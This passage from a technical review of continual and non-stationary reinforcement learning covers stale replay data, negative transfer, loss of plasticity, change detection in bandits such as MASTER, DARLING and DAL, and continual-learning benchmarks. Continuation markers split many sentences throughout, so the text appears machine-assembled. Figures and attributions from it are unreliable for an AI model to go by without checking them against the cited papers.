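Yang's description of the third agent is ambiguous. In one passage, the reset replaces deleting data, but in another, the two responses differ only in whether the agent discards its learned dynamics. If the third agent kept its old data and still recovered, then old weights must have helped hold the passive agent back.

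When gravity rose by only 50%, most of the old data were still good enough to learn from, and deleting them hurt performance. The passive agent returned to about 900, its level before the change, while the agent that deleted old data levelled off at about 716.

The experiment was small, with one walking task and three runs for each response, all starting from the same trained agent. In the main comparisons, the response came at the known moment of the change. A separate test on doubled gravity used a CUSUM detector to time the response, and the agent that deleted data still beat the passive one by about 203 in the later period.

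Yang and colleagues followed this up with five runs per condition, more kinds of change and a second body. They also tried a buffer that held only the newest 10,000 transitions, a uniform sample of the same size, and a full buffer that the agent cleared once, at the first change. In the recurring condition, motor strength switched between full and half every 20,000 frames.

| Change in motor strength | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Uniform sample of 10,000 | Cleared once |
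|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved permanently | 220 | 288 | 128 | 425 |
| Halved and restored repeatedly | 487 | 287 | 249 | 312 |

After the permanent change, the agent did worse with the uniform sample than with the full history, so the benefit of keeping only recent data did not come simply from having less data. Clearing the buffer once worked better than always limiting it to recent data, probably because the agent could keep everything it collected under the new conditions. When the old conditions repeatedly came back, every way of discarding data reduced the return.

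The size of the change mattered about as much as whether it was permanent. Keeping only recent data lowered the return by 154 when motor strength fell by 40%, but raised it by 68 when motor strength fell by 50%. When nothing changed, keeping only recent data lowered the return from 936 to 735.

Keeping only recent data also helped a simulated half-cheetah after damage, but it made almost no difference to TD-MPC2, another agent that learns a model. TD-MPC2 still scored near 800 after the damage with its full history, so the old data had done it little harm. On the walker, a buffer designed to preserve a varied mix of past experience averaged 387 after motor strength halved, compared with 323 for recent data only and 177 for the full history. It also did as well as the full history when the change kept reversing. An agent may therefore not have to choose between keeping all its old data and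 deleting it, though the varied buffer reduced performance somewhat when nothing changed.

### Negative transfer

An agent can learn a new task badly after an old one even if nothing protects what it learned before. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on one task after another with plain fine-tuning in *Reset & Distill* (2024), whose final version is titled *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

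A robot arm easily learned from scratch to push an object past a wall. But after first learning to sweep an object into a hole, it failed completely at the pushing task, with both PPO and SAC. Researchers call this negative transfer, which means that learning one task leaves the agent worse at the next than if it had started from scratch. In 780 experiments on pairs of tasks, the effect varied with the task order and the algorithm, and was generally worse with PPO.

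Ahn and colleagues then measured transfer over longer sequences as the success rate on each task just after training on it, minus the success rate from scratch. They chose an "easy" sequence with little negative transfer for SAC and a "hard" one with a lot, and drew up a third at random. These are the results for PPO:

| Method | Transfer, easy | Transfer, hard | Transfer, random | Forgetting, hard |
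|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.379 | −0.624 | −0.425 | 0.331 |
| EWC | −0.536 | −0.676 | −0.375 | 0.281 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.425 | −0.608 | −0.438 | 0.043 |
| Reset & Distill | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.029 |

This comes close to the comparison missing from Liu and colleagues' ViZDoom tests, between the same agent with and without protection against forgetting. Behavioural cloning nearly eliminated forgetting, but transfer was about the same as with fine-tuning. EWC transferred worse than fine-tuning on two sequences and better on the third. With SAC, EWC did slightly better than fine-tuning on two sequences and worse on one. In these experiments, most of the harm came from starting with the old weights rather than from protecting them. However, the tasks involved different objects and goals, so the results do not show how much protection hurts adaptation when the same situation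 suddenly requires the opposite action.

Reset & Distill avoids the problem by using two networks. The first learns the current task from random weights. The second then learns to imitate it, while rehearsing stored examples of how the first network acted on earlier tasks. The agent resets the first network before each new task, so the old skills kept in the second network don't influence new learning.

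Old features can hurt learning even when the new network starts from random weights. Ahn and colleagues tested a version of Progress & Compress in which a freshly reset network also received features from the network that stored old skills. This network also struggled with the pushing task, but it learned the task when those features were removed. Rusu and colleagues had found that a new column can learn to ignore unhelpful features from older ones, but this result shows that a new network does not always do so in the time available.

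### Loss of plasticity and primacy bias

A network can also lose its ability to learn, whatever the next task is. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, distinguish this from catastrophic forgetting. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. The tasks did not get harder. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, and sometimes worse.

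They found the same decline in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant, trained with standard PPO, had to walk forwards while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. It had learned to walk well by the time of the first change, but then did worse with each new level of friction. In another test, friction never changed. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. The agent had no replay buffer and no protection against forgetting, and in the second test its knowledge of the floor never became outdated.

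One sign of the problem is a growing number of dormant units. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, the unit passes back no gradient, so training can no longer change its incoming weights. Dohare and colleagues found that most of the ant's units had become dormant. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a tiny share of the least useful units new random weights at each step. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it kept the ant learning. It does not need task boundaries, but it has no way to preserve old skills that the agent is not using.

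*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a similar decline in DQN and Rainbow, two algorithms that learn action values. Changing the type of unit reduced the decline but did not stop old and new learning from interfering with each other. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually.

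Negative transfer follows a different pattern. In Ahn and colleagues' first experiment, the arm failed at the pushing task but did much better at a third task, closing a window. A general loss of plasticity would have made the third task hard as well. Four remedies for loss of plasticity also didn't fix the failure at the pushing task.

Primacy bias is a third way for an agent to learn badly without any change in its environment. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define it as the tendency to overfit to early experience and then make poor use of later evidence. They found that periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks. These resets leave the replay buffer intact, so the new weights can quickly relearn from everything the agent has seen. If the environment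 then changed, new weights would be trained on stale data. In the flipped-reward example, a network reset just after the change would learn the value +1 again.

Resets can also help when observations are noisy. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three simulated control tasks. Methods that preserve plasticity made SAC more robust on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with observation noise. In the most difficult settings, however, unstable value learning was the main cause of failure, rather than a gradual loss of plasticity.

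Training a fresh network alongside the old one can help identify why adaptation is slow. If the fresh network learns faster from the same data, the problem comes from the old weights, whether through negative transfer, loss of plasticity or a penalty. If both networks learn equally slowly from the full buffer but a fresh network learns well from recent data alone, the cause is stale data.

### What to discard

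Which knowledge goes stale depends on what changed. The table applies the definitions of the different kinds of knowledge to three changes.

| Change | Stored data | Dynamics model | Values | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward falls at one place | Wrong rewards there, right dynamics | Right | Wrong wherever the agent would go on to that place | Usually still useful |
| All motors weaken | Right rewards, wrong dynamics | Wrong for most movements | Wrong almost everywhere | Usually still useful |
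| The camera lens clouds over | Images no longer match what the agent sees | Right if it uses physical states, wrong if it predicts images | Right for the physical state, but the agent may misjudge the state | Partly wrong |

After a local change, values become outdated across more states than other kinds of knowledge do. Suppose the reward at a goal falls from 4 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Ten steps from the goal, its contribution to the value falls from 1.39 to 0.35, although nothing has changed there. An agent with a good dynamics model can correct its reward estimate for the goal and recompute the other values by planning. Without a model, it has to revisit the states along the way or relearn their values from stored transitions. Störck and colleagues' value decay removes old values faster in places the agent no longer visits, but it also erodes values that are still correct.

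Discarding data has the most lasting effect, because everything else the agent learns comes from its data. If it resets its values or its dynamics model but keeps training on a stale buffer, it will partly relearn what it discarded. Deleting old data while keeping the values or model is less of a problem. When Yang's walker did this with its dynamics model, the model started out wrong but soon adjusted to the new data, and the agent avoided the second drop in performance that came with a reset.

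The evidence on whether to keep old features is mixed. The walker's observations meant the same after the change as before, so Yang argues that its encoder remained useful and only the dynamics needed relearning. BADA likewise did better than PPO restarted from scratch in ViZDoom, where the screen still showed the same kind of scene. But Ahn and colleagues' robot arm agent learned new tasks reliably only when it discarded the old features along with everything else. Similar-looking changes can call for different responses, so an agent might do best to train a fresh network alongside the old one for a while and keep whichever learns faster. That would roughly double the computation during each comparison, and the agent would still need some sign of a change to know when to start one.

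## How quickly and reliably an unannounced change can be found

An agent soon detects when its usual behaviour starts to earn less, but it may never detect that an alternative has become better. In a two-armed bandit where arm A pays 0.6 on average and arm B pays 0.5, an agent that always plays A will see any decline in A, but if B improves to 0.9, its data will look the same as before.

Good learning algorithms for fixed environments behave almost like this agent. They try an inferior arm only about $\log T$ times in $T$ steps, as Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*. An algorithm that has tried B 200 times by step 1,000 will take until step 1,000,000 to try it another 200 times. Huang and colleagues therefore add forced exploration, which makes the agent play every arm on a schedule regardless of its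 estimates.

### The cost of probing and the cost of delay

Suppose B improves to 0.9 after 100,000 steps, and the agent plays B once every $m$ steps to check on it. Before the change, each of these probes costs 0.1. If rewards are either 0 or 1 and the agent accepts one false alarm in 10,000 probes, the delay formula for CUSUM gives about 25 probes to detect the change. Those take $25m$ steps, and the agent loses 0.3 at nearly every one. Its total loss is about

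$$0.1\times\frac{100{,}000}{m} + 0.3\times 25m$$

| Steps between probes | Cost of probing | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 38 | 2,038 |
| 37 | 270 | 278 | 548 |
| 500 | 20 | 3,750 | 3,770 |

An agent that never probed would keep losing 0.3 per step after the change. The best interval between probes and the smallest possible loss both grow with the square root of the time before the change. If B improved after 400,000 steps, the agent should probe every 73 steps and would lose about 1,095. But the agent doesn't know when the change will come or how large it will be, so it can't calculate the best interval in advance.

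A better schedule for trying B would still have worst-case regret that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. If the agent tries B $n$ times in $T$ steps, some stretch of about $T/n$ steps contains no tries. If B is the better arm only during that stretch, the agent loses $0.3\,T/n$ there, in addition to the $0.1n$ it loses by trying B at other times. For any $n$, the sum is at least about $0.35\sqrt{T}$. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation* (Madhusudanarao and Singh, 2026) cites a 2011 result by Garivier and Moulines that worst-case regret grows at least this fast even with only two changes.

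An agent that knew the change times could do better in some environments than one that has to detect them. For $A$ arms, $N$ changes and $T$ steps, Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret of order $AN\log(T/N)$ when the arms differ by a fixed amount, and $\sqrt{ANT}$ in the worst case. Their proofs compare environments that all change at the same moments, so the bounds don't include any regret from having to find the changes. Huang and colleagues suspect that an agent without the change times cannot reach the logarithmic bound. Such an agent can reach the worst-case bound, up to logarithmic factors, if the changes are far enough apart. In the worst case, the arms differ so little that even an agent that knows the change times takes a long time to find the best one.

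### MASTER and its promised regret

The agent in the example had to choose its probing interval without knowing when B would improve. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed an algorithm called MASTER that requires no information about the number, timing or size of changes. It takes an existing algorithm for fixed environments and adds a schedule of fresh starts and two tests. Leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the environment, it promises a regret of at most

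$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\;\; \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T}\right\}$$

where $L$ is the number of changes plus one and $\Delta$ is the total amount of change. The first expression suits a few abrupt changes and the second suits slow drift. With a million steps and $L = 10$, the first gives about 3,200. Wei and Luo note that restarts at fixed intervals, sliding windows and discounting achieve at best $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or about 21,500, even if the agent knows $L$.

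MASTER works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. One copy of the learning algorithm covers the whole block. MASTER also divides the block into intervals of each shorter length and decides at random whether to start a fresh copy in each interval. A block of 1,024 steps would typically have, for example, about two extra copies lasting 256 steps, four lasting 64 steps and 32 lasting a single step. At each step, the shortest scheduled copy chooses the action and learns from the result, while the others pause. A copy that starts after B has improved has no old estimates, so it tries both arms and can discover that B is better.

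Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. The first test checks for improvements, raising an alarm if a finished copy earned much more on average than the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. The second checks for declines, raising an alarm if the agent has earned much less than the estimates predicted. After either alarm, MASTER discards everything and returns to blocks of one step.

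### Why MASTER's tests do not fire

The thresholds for "much more" and "much less" are very high. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated when rewards between 0 and 1 could possibly exceed them. In a run of $T$ steps, the threshold for the first test is at least

$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T+1)\,\log T}{\sqrt{T}}$$

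For 100,000 steps the threshold is about 35, but the difference it applies to can never exceed 1. The threshold drops below 1 only when $T$ reaches about 1.24 billion. The second test's threshold is a third as high, so it drops below 1 at about 80 million steps. These are the most favourable figures. For a two-armed bandit with the settings that Wei and Luo propose, Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum at 143 billion steps, or about 450 years at ten choices a second.

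The regret guarantee has the same problem. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over $T$ steps cannot exceed $T$, so a bound above $T$ guarantees nothing. With its constants and logarithms included, this bound stays above $T$ until $T$ reaches about $4\times10^{14}$.

Simulations matched the calculation. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran five-armed bandits for 100,000 steps with between 10 and 3,163 evenly spaced changes, and MASTER never declared one. When the changes were fairly large, it performed much like an algorithm that restarted at random with a 5% chance at every step. GLR-klUCB, an established bandit algorithm with a change detector, declared an average of 8.3 changes when there were 10. In a harder version, where the worst arm became the best by a margin of only 0.005 to 0.05, GLR-klUCB declared 1.2 of 10. These results are evidence against MASTER's thresholds more than against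 its idea of starting fresh copies at many timescales, which might work better with lower thresholds.

In the DARLING paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in MASTER's regret proof. The proof counts the random decisions MASTER makes before it starts a copy at a useful time, and treats them as independent, each with a fixed probability. But it counts only decisions made before the block ends, and the tests can end a block early depending on which copies the earlier decisions started. Knowing that the block is still running therefore changes the probabilities, and the decisions are no longer independent. Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt that the error is easy to fix. The claimed regret bound could still be correct, but the published proof does not establish it.

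### DARLING: separate episodes for detection

The same group designed DARLING as a replacement. Like MASTER, DARLING runs an existing algorithm for fixed environments and restarts that algorithm after an alarm. MASTER tests whether the agent collects as much reward as it should, while DARLING tests the environment directly. At regular intervals, it inserts a probing episode in which the agent chooses every action at random. It uses the data from these episodes only to look for changes, not to train the learner.

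DARLING keeps a record of the rewards for every combination of state, action and time step. For each combination, it also keeps a record for every possible next state, adding a 1 if the action led there and a 0 if not. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, that makes 400 reward records and 4,000 transition records. DARLING tests the two kinds of record separately, so it can detect a change in dynamics even if the rewards don't change.

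In the experiments, both tests use a generalised likelihood ratio. For each way of splitting a record of $n$ entries after entry $k$, the test computes

$$k\;\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:k},\,\hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-k)\;\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{k+1:n},\,\hat\mu_{1:n})$$

Here $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the average of entries $i$ to $j$, and $\mathrm{kl}$ is the KL divergence between two coin tosses whose probabilities of success are those averages. The result is large if the averages before and after the split differ by more than chance would explain. The alarm threshold is $\log(n^{3/2}\sqrt{T})$ for a run of $T$ episodes. If an action's first 1,000 rewards averaged 0.5 and later ones average 0.9, the test needs about 45 of the later ones to raise an alarm when $T$ is 50,000. Unlike CUSUM, the test does not require knowing either distribution in advance. After one alarm in any record, DARLING resets the learner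 and clears every record.

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $N_T$ changes leads to a regret of at least order

$$\sqrt{S A H^3 N_T T}$$

In the proof, the agent walks through a tree of choices to one of many endpoints. Almost every combination of endpoint, action and time step gives an even chance of reaching a state that pays reward. One combination gives a slightly better chance, and after a change the best combination may be the one the agent tries least. The agent therefore has to search through roughly $SAH$ combinations again. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 5 changes and 50,000 episodes, the expression equals 100,000, ignoring constant factors, out of a maximum reward of 500,000. Quadrupling the number of changes would double the expression.

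DARLING's regret matches this bound up to logarithmic factors under two assumptions. The first is that changes are far enough apart for the agent to collect enough probing data before and after each one. The second is that random actions reach every state at every time step with at least some minimum probability. The second assumption can be demanding. In a combination lock where the agent must choose correctly among four actions ten times in a row to reach a state, random actions will get there about once in a million episodes, so DARLING would take a very long time to notice a change in that state.

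The guarantee also needs very long runs. The theorem sets the share of probing episodes after $k-1$ restarts to

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sqrt{kSAH}}{2\sqrt{T}\,\log^2 T}$$

In the 10-state environment, using natural logarithms, this means one probing episode in about 2,600 when $T$ is 50,000. Even if random actions visit all states equally often, the agent samples a given combination of state, action and time step once in 105,000 episodes on average, which is about twice the length of the run. The run would have to last about 1.2 billion episodes to collect 20 samples of each combination before the first restart. DARLING's proof, like MASTER's, therefore does not explain how well the method works in short runs.

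Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all their experiments violate the theorem's assumptions. DARLING still earned the most reward in all ten test environments over 50,000 episodes, with an average of up to 659 changes, and it also did well under gradual drift. These results are better evidence for using DARLING than the theorem is, but they measure total reward, not how many changes it found or how quickly.

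### Detection Augmented Learning

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports detection delays for DAL, a similar method that applies only to bandits. DAL combines three separately replaceable parts: a bandit algorithm, a change detector and a schedule of forced exploration.

DAL does not have to probe every action if the actions' rewards are related. In a linear bandit, each action's average reward is a weighted sum of the same $d$ unknown numbers. Probing $d$ suitably chosen actions is then enough to expose any change in the rewards, so an agent with 100 actions described by 10 numbers each needs to probe only 10 of them. For $N_e$ probed actions and $N$ changes, the regret is at most of order

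$$(N+1)\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{N+1}\right) + \sqrt{N_e\,(N+1)\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $R(n)$ is the bandit algorithm's regret over $n$ steps in a fixed environment. The first term is what the algorithm would lose if it restarted at the true change points, spaced evenly. The second covers forced exploration. As with DARLING, the theorem requires detectable changes that are far enough apart. It matches or improves the best earlier bounds in all the bandit settings the paper considers.

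The standard schedule probes the actions in rotation. Gerogiannis and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that gives more probes to the actions whose records show the strongest signs of change. They compared the two on linear bandits whose rewards changed at random times.

| Steps in the run | Choice of probes | Changes found | Average delay when found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Rotation | 5.1 of 9.3 | 1,624 steps |
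| 50,000 | Learned | 6.3 of 9.3 | 1,030 steps |
| 1,000,000 | Rotation | 13.1 of 15.7 | 7,482 steps |
| 1,000,000 | Learned | 13.9 of 15.7 | 3,288 steps |

In the shorter runs, changes were about 5,700 steps apart on average. An agent that probed in rotation missed nearly half of them. When it did find a change, it had already acted on outdated estimates for more than a quarter of a typical interval between changes. Learning where to probe barely affected regret in runs of 50,000 steps but lowered it by about 13% in runs of a million steps.

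These detectors used only the probes. In DAL's other experiments with a limited set of actions, the detector also used the bandit algorithm's ordinary data, which often let it detect changes sooner. DAL had lower regret than the competing methods across nine kinds of simulated bandit, and it performed best or nearly best on nine real datasets.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL under gradual drift against WeightUCB, which discounts old data and was given the true amount of drift. When drift was slowest, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one type of bandit and 3.4 times in another. As drift became faster, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL in two of the three types tested. DAL's estimates were then going out of date before its detector had enough evidence to trigger a restart.

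### When a change shows up in normal operation

Forced exploration is unnecessary if every harmful change disturbs what the agent already observes. Madhusudanarao and Singh study a controller that must keep the output $y$ of a machine close to zero. In its simplest form, the machine follows

$$y_{t+1} = a\,y_t + b\,u_t + w_{t+1}$$

where $u$ is the controller's input and $w$ is random disturbance with variance $\sigma^2$. The best input, $u_t = -(a/b)\,y_t$, cancels everything except the disturbance, so the average of $y^2$ equals $\sigma^2$. Suppose $b = 1$ and wear raises $a$ from 0.5 to 0.9. The old controller now leaves $y_{t+1} = 0.4\,y_t + w_{t+1}$, and the average of $y^2$ rises to $\sigma^2/(1-0.4^2)$, or about $1.19\,\sigma^2$. The controller can detect this from its ordinary readings. If $a$ and $b$ both doubled instead, the average would stay the same, but the old controller would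 still be the best one.

Their algorithm, PIECE-CD, explores only at the start and after each alarm. With high probability its regret is at most of order $(C+1)\log T$ for $C$ changes, where regret is the sum of the squared outputs that perfect control would have avoided. The proof assumes that the changes are far enough apart, that each one raises the output by at least a known amount, and that the controller knows the variance of the disturbance. Its constants are so large that, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, outputs no larger than 2 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula for the example above requires averaging about 7.7 million readings, even in a run of only a million steps.

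Ordinary operation reveals many changes to a robot's body. MBCD could detect headwinds and faulty joints without probing, because each step the half-cheetah took also tested MBCD's model. But ordinary operation does not reveal an improvement such as the safe lava in Balloch's maze, so an agent still has to explore to find one.

### The computational argument for restarting

MASTER, DARLING and DAL all start learning from scratch after an alarm. Gerogiannis and colleagues justify their focus on restarts partly by a result about computing time. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) study an agent that has already solved its environment when the transition probabilities for one action in one state change. They prove that keeping the value of the starting state approximately correct takes, in the worst case, time almost proportional to $S\times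 A\times H$ per change. That is nearly the size of the whole problem, so they suggest that restarting may be preferable to updating.

The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to find values for $n$ true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Under this conjecture, the time required approaches $2^n$ as the number of variables allowed in each condition grows. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a weaker conjecture that the strong version implies, so both are false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

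Part of Papadimitriou and Peng's argument does not depend on the hypothesis. They start from a search problem: given two collections of $n$ sets, $B_1,\dots,B_n$ and $C_1,\dots,C_n$, tell whether some $B$ contains a whole $C$ or every overlap between a $B$ and a $C$ is tiny. Comparing all the pairs takes about $n^2$ steps. They turn this problem into an environment where the agent chooses a set $B$ and moves to one of its elements, which leads to reward only if it also belongs to the current $C$. A short series of updates replaces one $C$ with the next. The starting state's value is noticeably higher when some $B$ contains the current $C$, so an agent that could update this value quickly could also solve the search problem quickly.

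That translation is valid whether or not the hypothesis is true, and so is their finding that updating is much easier when an environment only gains new actions. But their lower bound holds only if the search problem is hard, which they inferred from the hypothesis. Refuting the hypothesis leaves the bound unproved but does not disprove it, because the refutation alone does not provide a fast way to solve the search problem or to update values.

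Even if its assumption held, the result would only weakly support discarding what an agent has learned, because it concerns the time needed to recompute a value after a known change rather than the experience needed to learn about an unknown one.

### What a full restart wastes

Huang and colleagues' procedure restarts when any arm changes, even if the best arm remains the best. Suppose the best of 100 arms yields a reward of 0.8 and another improves from 0.2 to 0.3. The agent should carry on as before. If it restarts, it has to search all 100 arms again and can lose on the order of $\sqrt{100\times 10{,}000}$, or 1,000, units of reward over the next 10,000 steps.

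Huang and colleagues give two reasons for restarting anyway. Checking whether the best arm has changed takes about as much exploration as learning from scratch. And in earlier work where the agent knew nothing about the changes in advance, resetting only the changed arms had no clear practical advantage over a full reset and sometimes did worse. But arms in an ordinary bandit are quick to relearn, because the agent can play any of them at any time. In the LoCA test, an agent that forgot how to reach the second goal could not go back to relearn it. Most old data can also stay useful after a small change, as it did for Yang's walker when gravity rose by only 50%.

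DARLING's restarts have two further drawbacks. Each restart clears the agent's records, so the agent cannot detect another change until it has collected enough new data. The share of probing episodes also rises with the square root of the number of restarts, even if most of the alarms were false or came from changes too small to matter. After 99 restarts, the agent probes ten times as often as it did at first.

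DARLING can waste this much and still match the lower bound because the bound describes environments where a change can move the best option to wherever the agent has explored least, so old estimates are of little use. When a change is local, DARLING's records already show which reward or transition shifted and roughly by how much. An agent with a model could correct that one entry and plan again, but DARLING is designed for learners that do not keep a model.

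## What the benchmarks and scores reward

After each alarm, DARLING discards everything it has learned, yet it earned the most reward in all ten of its test environments. It would score badly on a benchmark that retests agents on every earlier task. The dispute over retention is therefore partly about what researchers measure.

### Four scores

Suppose an agent trains on $N$ tasks in turn, for $\Delta$ steps each and $T = N\Delta$ steps in total. Let $p_i(t)$ be its success rate on task $i$ at time $t$, between 0 and 1. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, report final average performance $P$ and forgetting $F$:

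$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(T) \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,p_i(i\Delta) - p_i(T)\,\big]$$

Forgetting is the drop in success on a task between the end of training on it and the end of the whole sequence. Their third score, forward transfer, compares the agent's average success while it trains on a task, $A_i$, with that of an agent that learns the task from scratch, $B_i$:

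$$FT_i = \frac{A_i - B_i}{1 - B_i} \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{(i-1)\Delta}^{i\Delta} p_i(t)\,dt$$

If each success pays a reward of 1, the average reward earned while learning is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

On a fixed sequence of environments, $R$ ranks agents in the same order as dynamic regret does.

These scores can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Two agents go through three phases, each with its own task, and no phase repeats. The retaining agent protects what it has learned, so it learns the second and third tasks more slowly. The forgetting agent learns each task quickly but forgets most of the previous one.

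For the other two scores, suppose the retaining agent's success rate is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7 at the end of the three phases, and the forgetting agent's is 0.9 each time. Suppose an agent starting from scratch would average 0.8 on the second and third tasks. Forward transfer in the table excludes the first task because no task comes before it.

| | Retaining agent | Forgetting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success during each phase | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
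| Final success on each task | 0.85, 0.85, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 |
| Final average performance | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Forgetting | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Forward transfer | −0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average reward earned | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The retaining agent scores better on both measures of retention, and the forgetting agent scores better on the other two. If the old phases are over, two thirds of the final average comes from tasks that will not recur.

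Final average performance suits a system that must be ready for any of its tasks at short notice, such as a general-purpose language model, or an agent that engineers will freeze after training. Reward earned suits an agent that works while it learns, like Lyft's matching system. Forward transfer shows whether earlier learning speeds up or slows down later learning. Forgetting is useful only for diagnosis, because an agent that never learns anything has nothing to forget and gets a perfect score of 0.

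Even if the old tasks return, which agent does better depends on how long they stay. In long phases, the forgetting agent can relearn each task and average 0.9 again. In visits too short for any learning, spread evenly over the three tasks, the forgetting agent would average 0.40 and the retaining agent 0.80. The retaining agent fell behind in the first three phases by the equivalent of half a phase of perfect success, so it would need short visits totaling 1.25 phases to catch up.

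Total reward can also be misleading. A robot that breaks an arm through bad luck in its first hour may earn little reward afterwards, however well it learns to work with the other arm. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) question the traditional view that learning ends once an agent has found an optimal policy. They propose an alternative score, deviation regret, which Behdin and colleagues recommend because it evaluates an agent by the situations it actually encounters.

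Researchers also use the same name for different scores. Pan and colleagues warn against confusing forward transfer, as defined above, with success on a task before any training on it. Nolle and colleagues measured this second score on their new parking layouts.

### Repeated tasks, announced changes and retests

Of the seven benchmarks that Pan and colleagues compare, six report average performance across tasks, and none lists the total reward earned during training. Reward is the main measure in two newer benchmarks, the *NS-Gym* toolkit (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and the *Forager* grid world (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

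| | Do conditions return? | Does the agent know of changes? | Do the experiments retest old tasks? | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | Yes, each task comes twice | Yes | Yes | Final average performance |
| NS-Gym | The user decides | The user decides | No | Reward per episode |
| Forager | In some versions | No | No | Average reward over the agent's lifetime |

In Continual World, a simulated robot arm trains on ten tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, for a million steps each, then repeats all ten. Wołczyk and colleagues ran each method 20 times, using SAC as the base algorithm. Two of these methods are PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task and freezes it, and "perfect memory", which replays data from all earlier tasks.

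| Method | Final performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Perfect memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning has the worst final performance but the best forward transfer. On a task where an agent starting from scratch would average 0.6, its transfer score corresponds to an average of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for EWC. The same base agent transferred worse with EWC than without it, and the gap was much larger than the uncertainty in the results. This is some of the clearest evidence that protecting old knowledge can slow new learning.

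Preventing forgetting doesn't have to slow the learning of new tasks, though. PackNet forgot nothing and learned new tasks about as fast as fine-tuning did, but it has to be given the number of tasks in advance and the identity of the current task. The researchers also chose each method's settings to maximise final average performance. A weaker EWC penalty might have slowed learning less but allowed more forgetting.

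Forward transfer fell between the first and second passes through the tasks, from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet, although memory should have helped on the second pass. The benchmark's rules may be part of the reason. Each task gets a new output layer on its second visit, and at every switch the agent empties its replay buffer and starts by collecting data with random actions. When Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on the same task twice in a row, keeping the buffer or exploring with the current policy improved transfer. The repeated sequence is therefore a poor measure of how much memory helps when earlier conditions return.

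Wołczyk and colleagues also give a reason to remember tasks that never return. They trained agents on three tasks in a row, where the first was good preparation for the third and the second was not. Learning the second task reduced the benefit of the first, and an agent that forgot less could have kept that benefit for the third.

Continual World cannot test whether an agent copes with unannounced changes. The agent observes only the positions of the robot arm's gripper and nearby objects, which do not reveal the task, so the benchmark has to supply the task's identity.

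NS-Gym lets users vary this information. They choose when a physical property changes (at every step, periodically or at random), how it changes, and what the agent is told about it. The agent may receive no notice, a signal that something has changed, or both that signal and the size of the change. For agents that plan, NS-Gym can also supply an up-to-date model of the environment.

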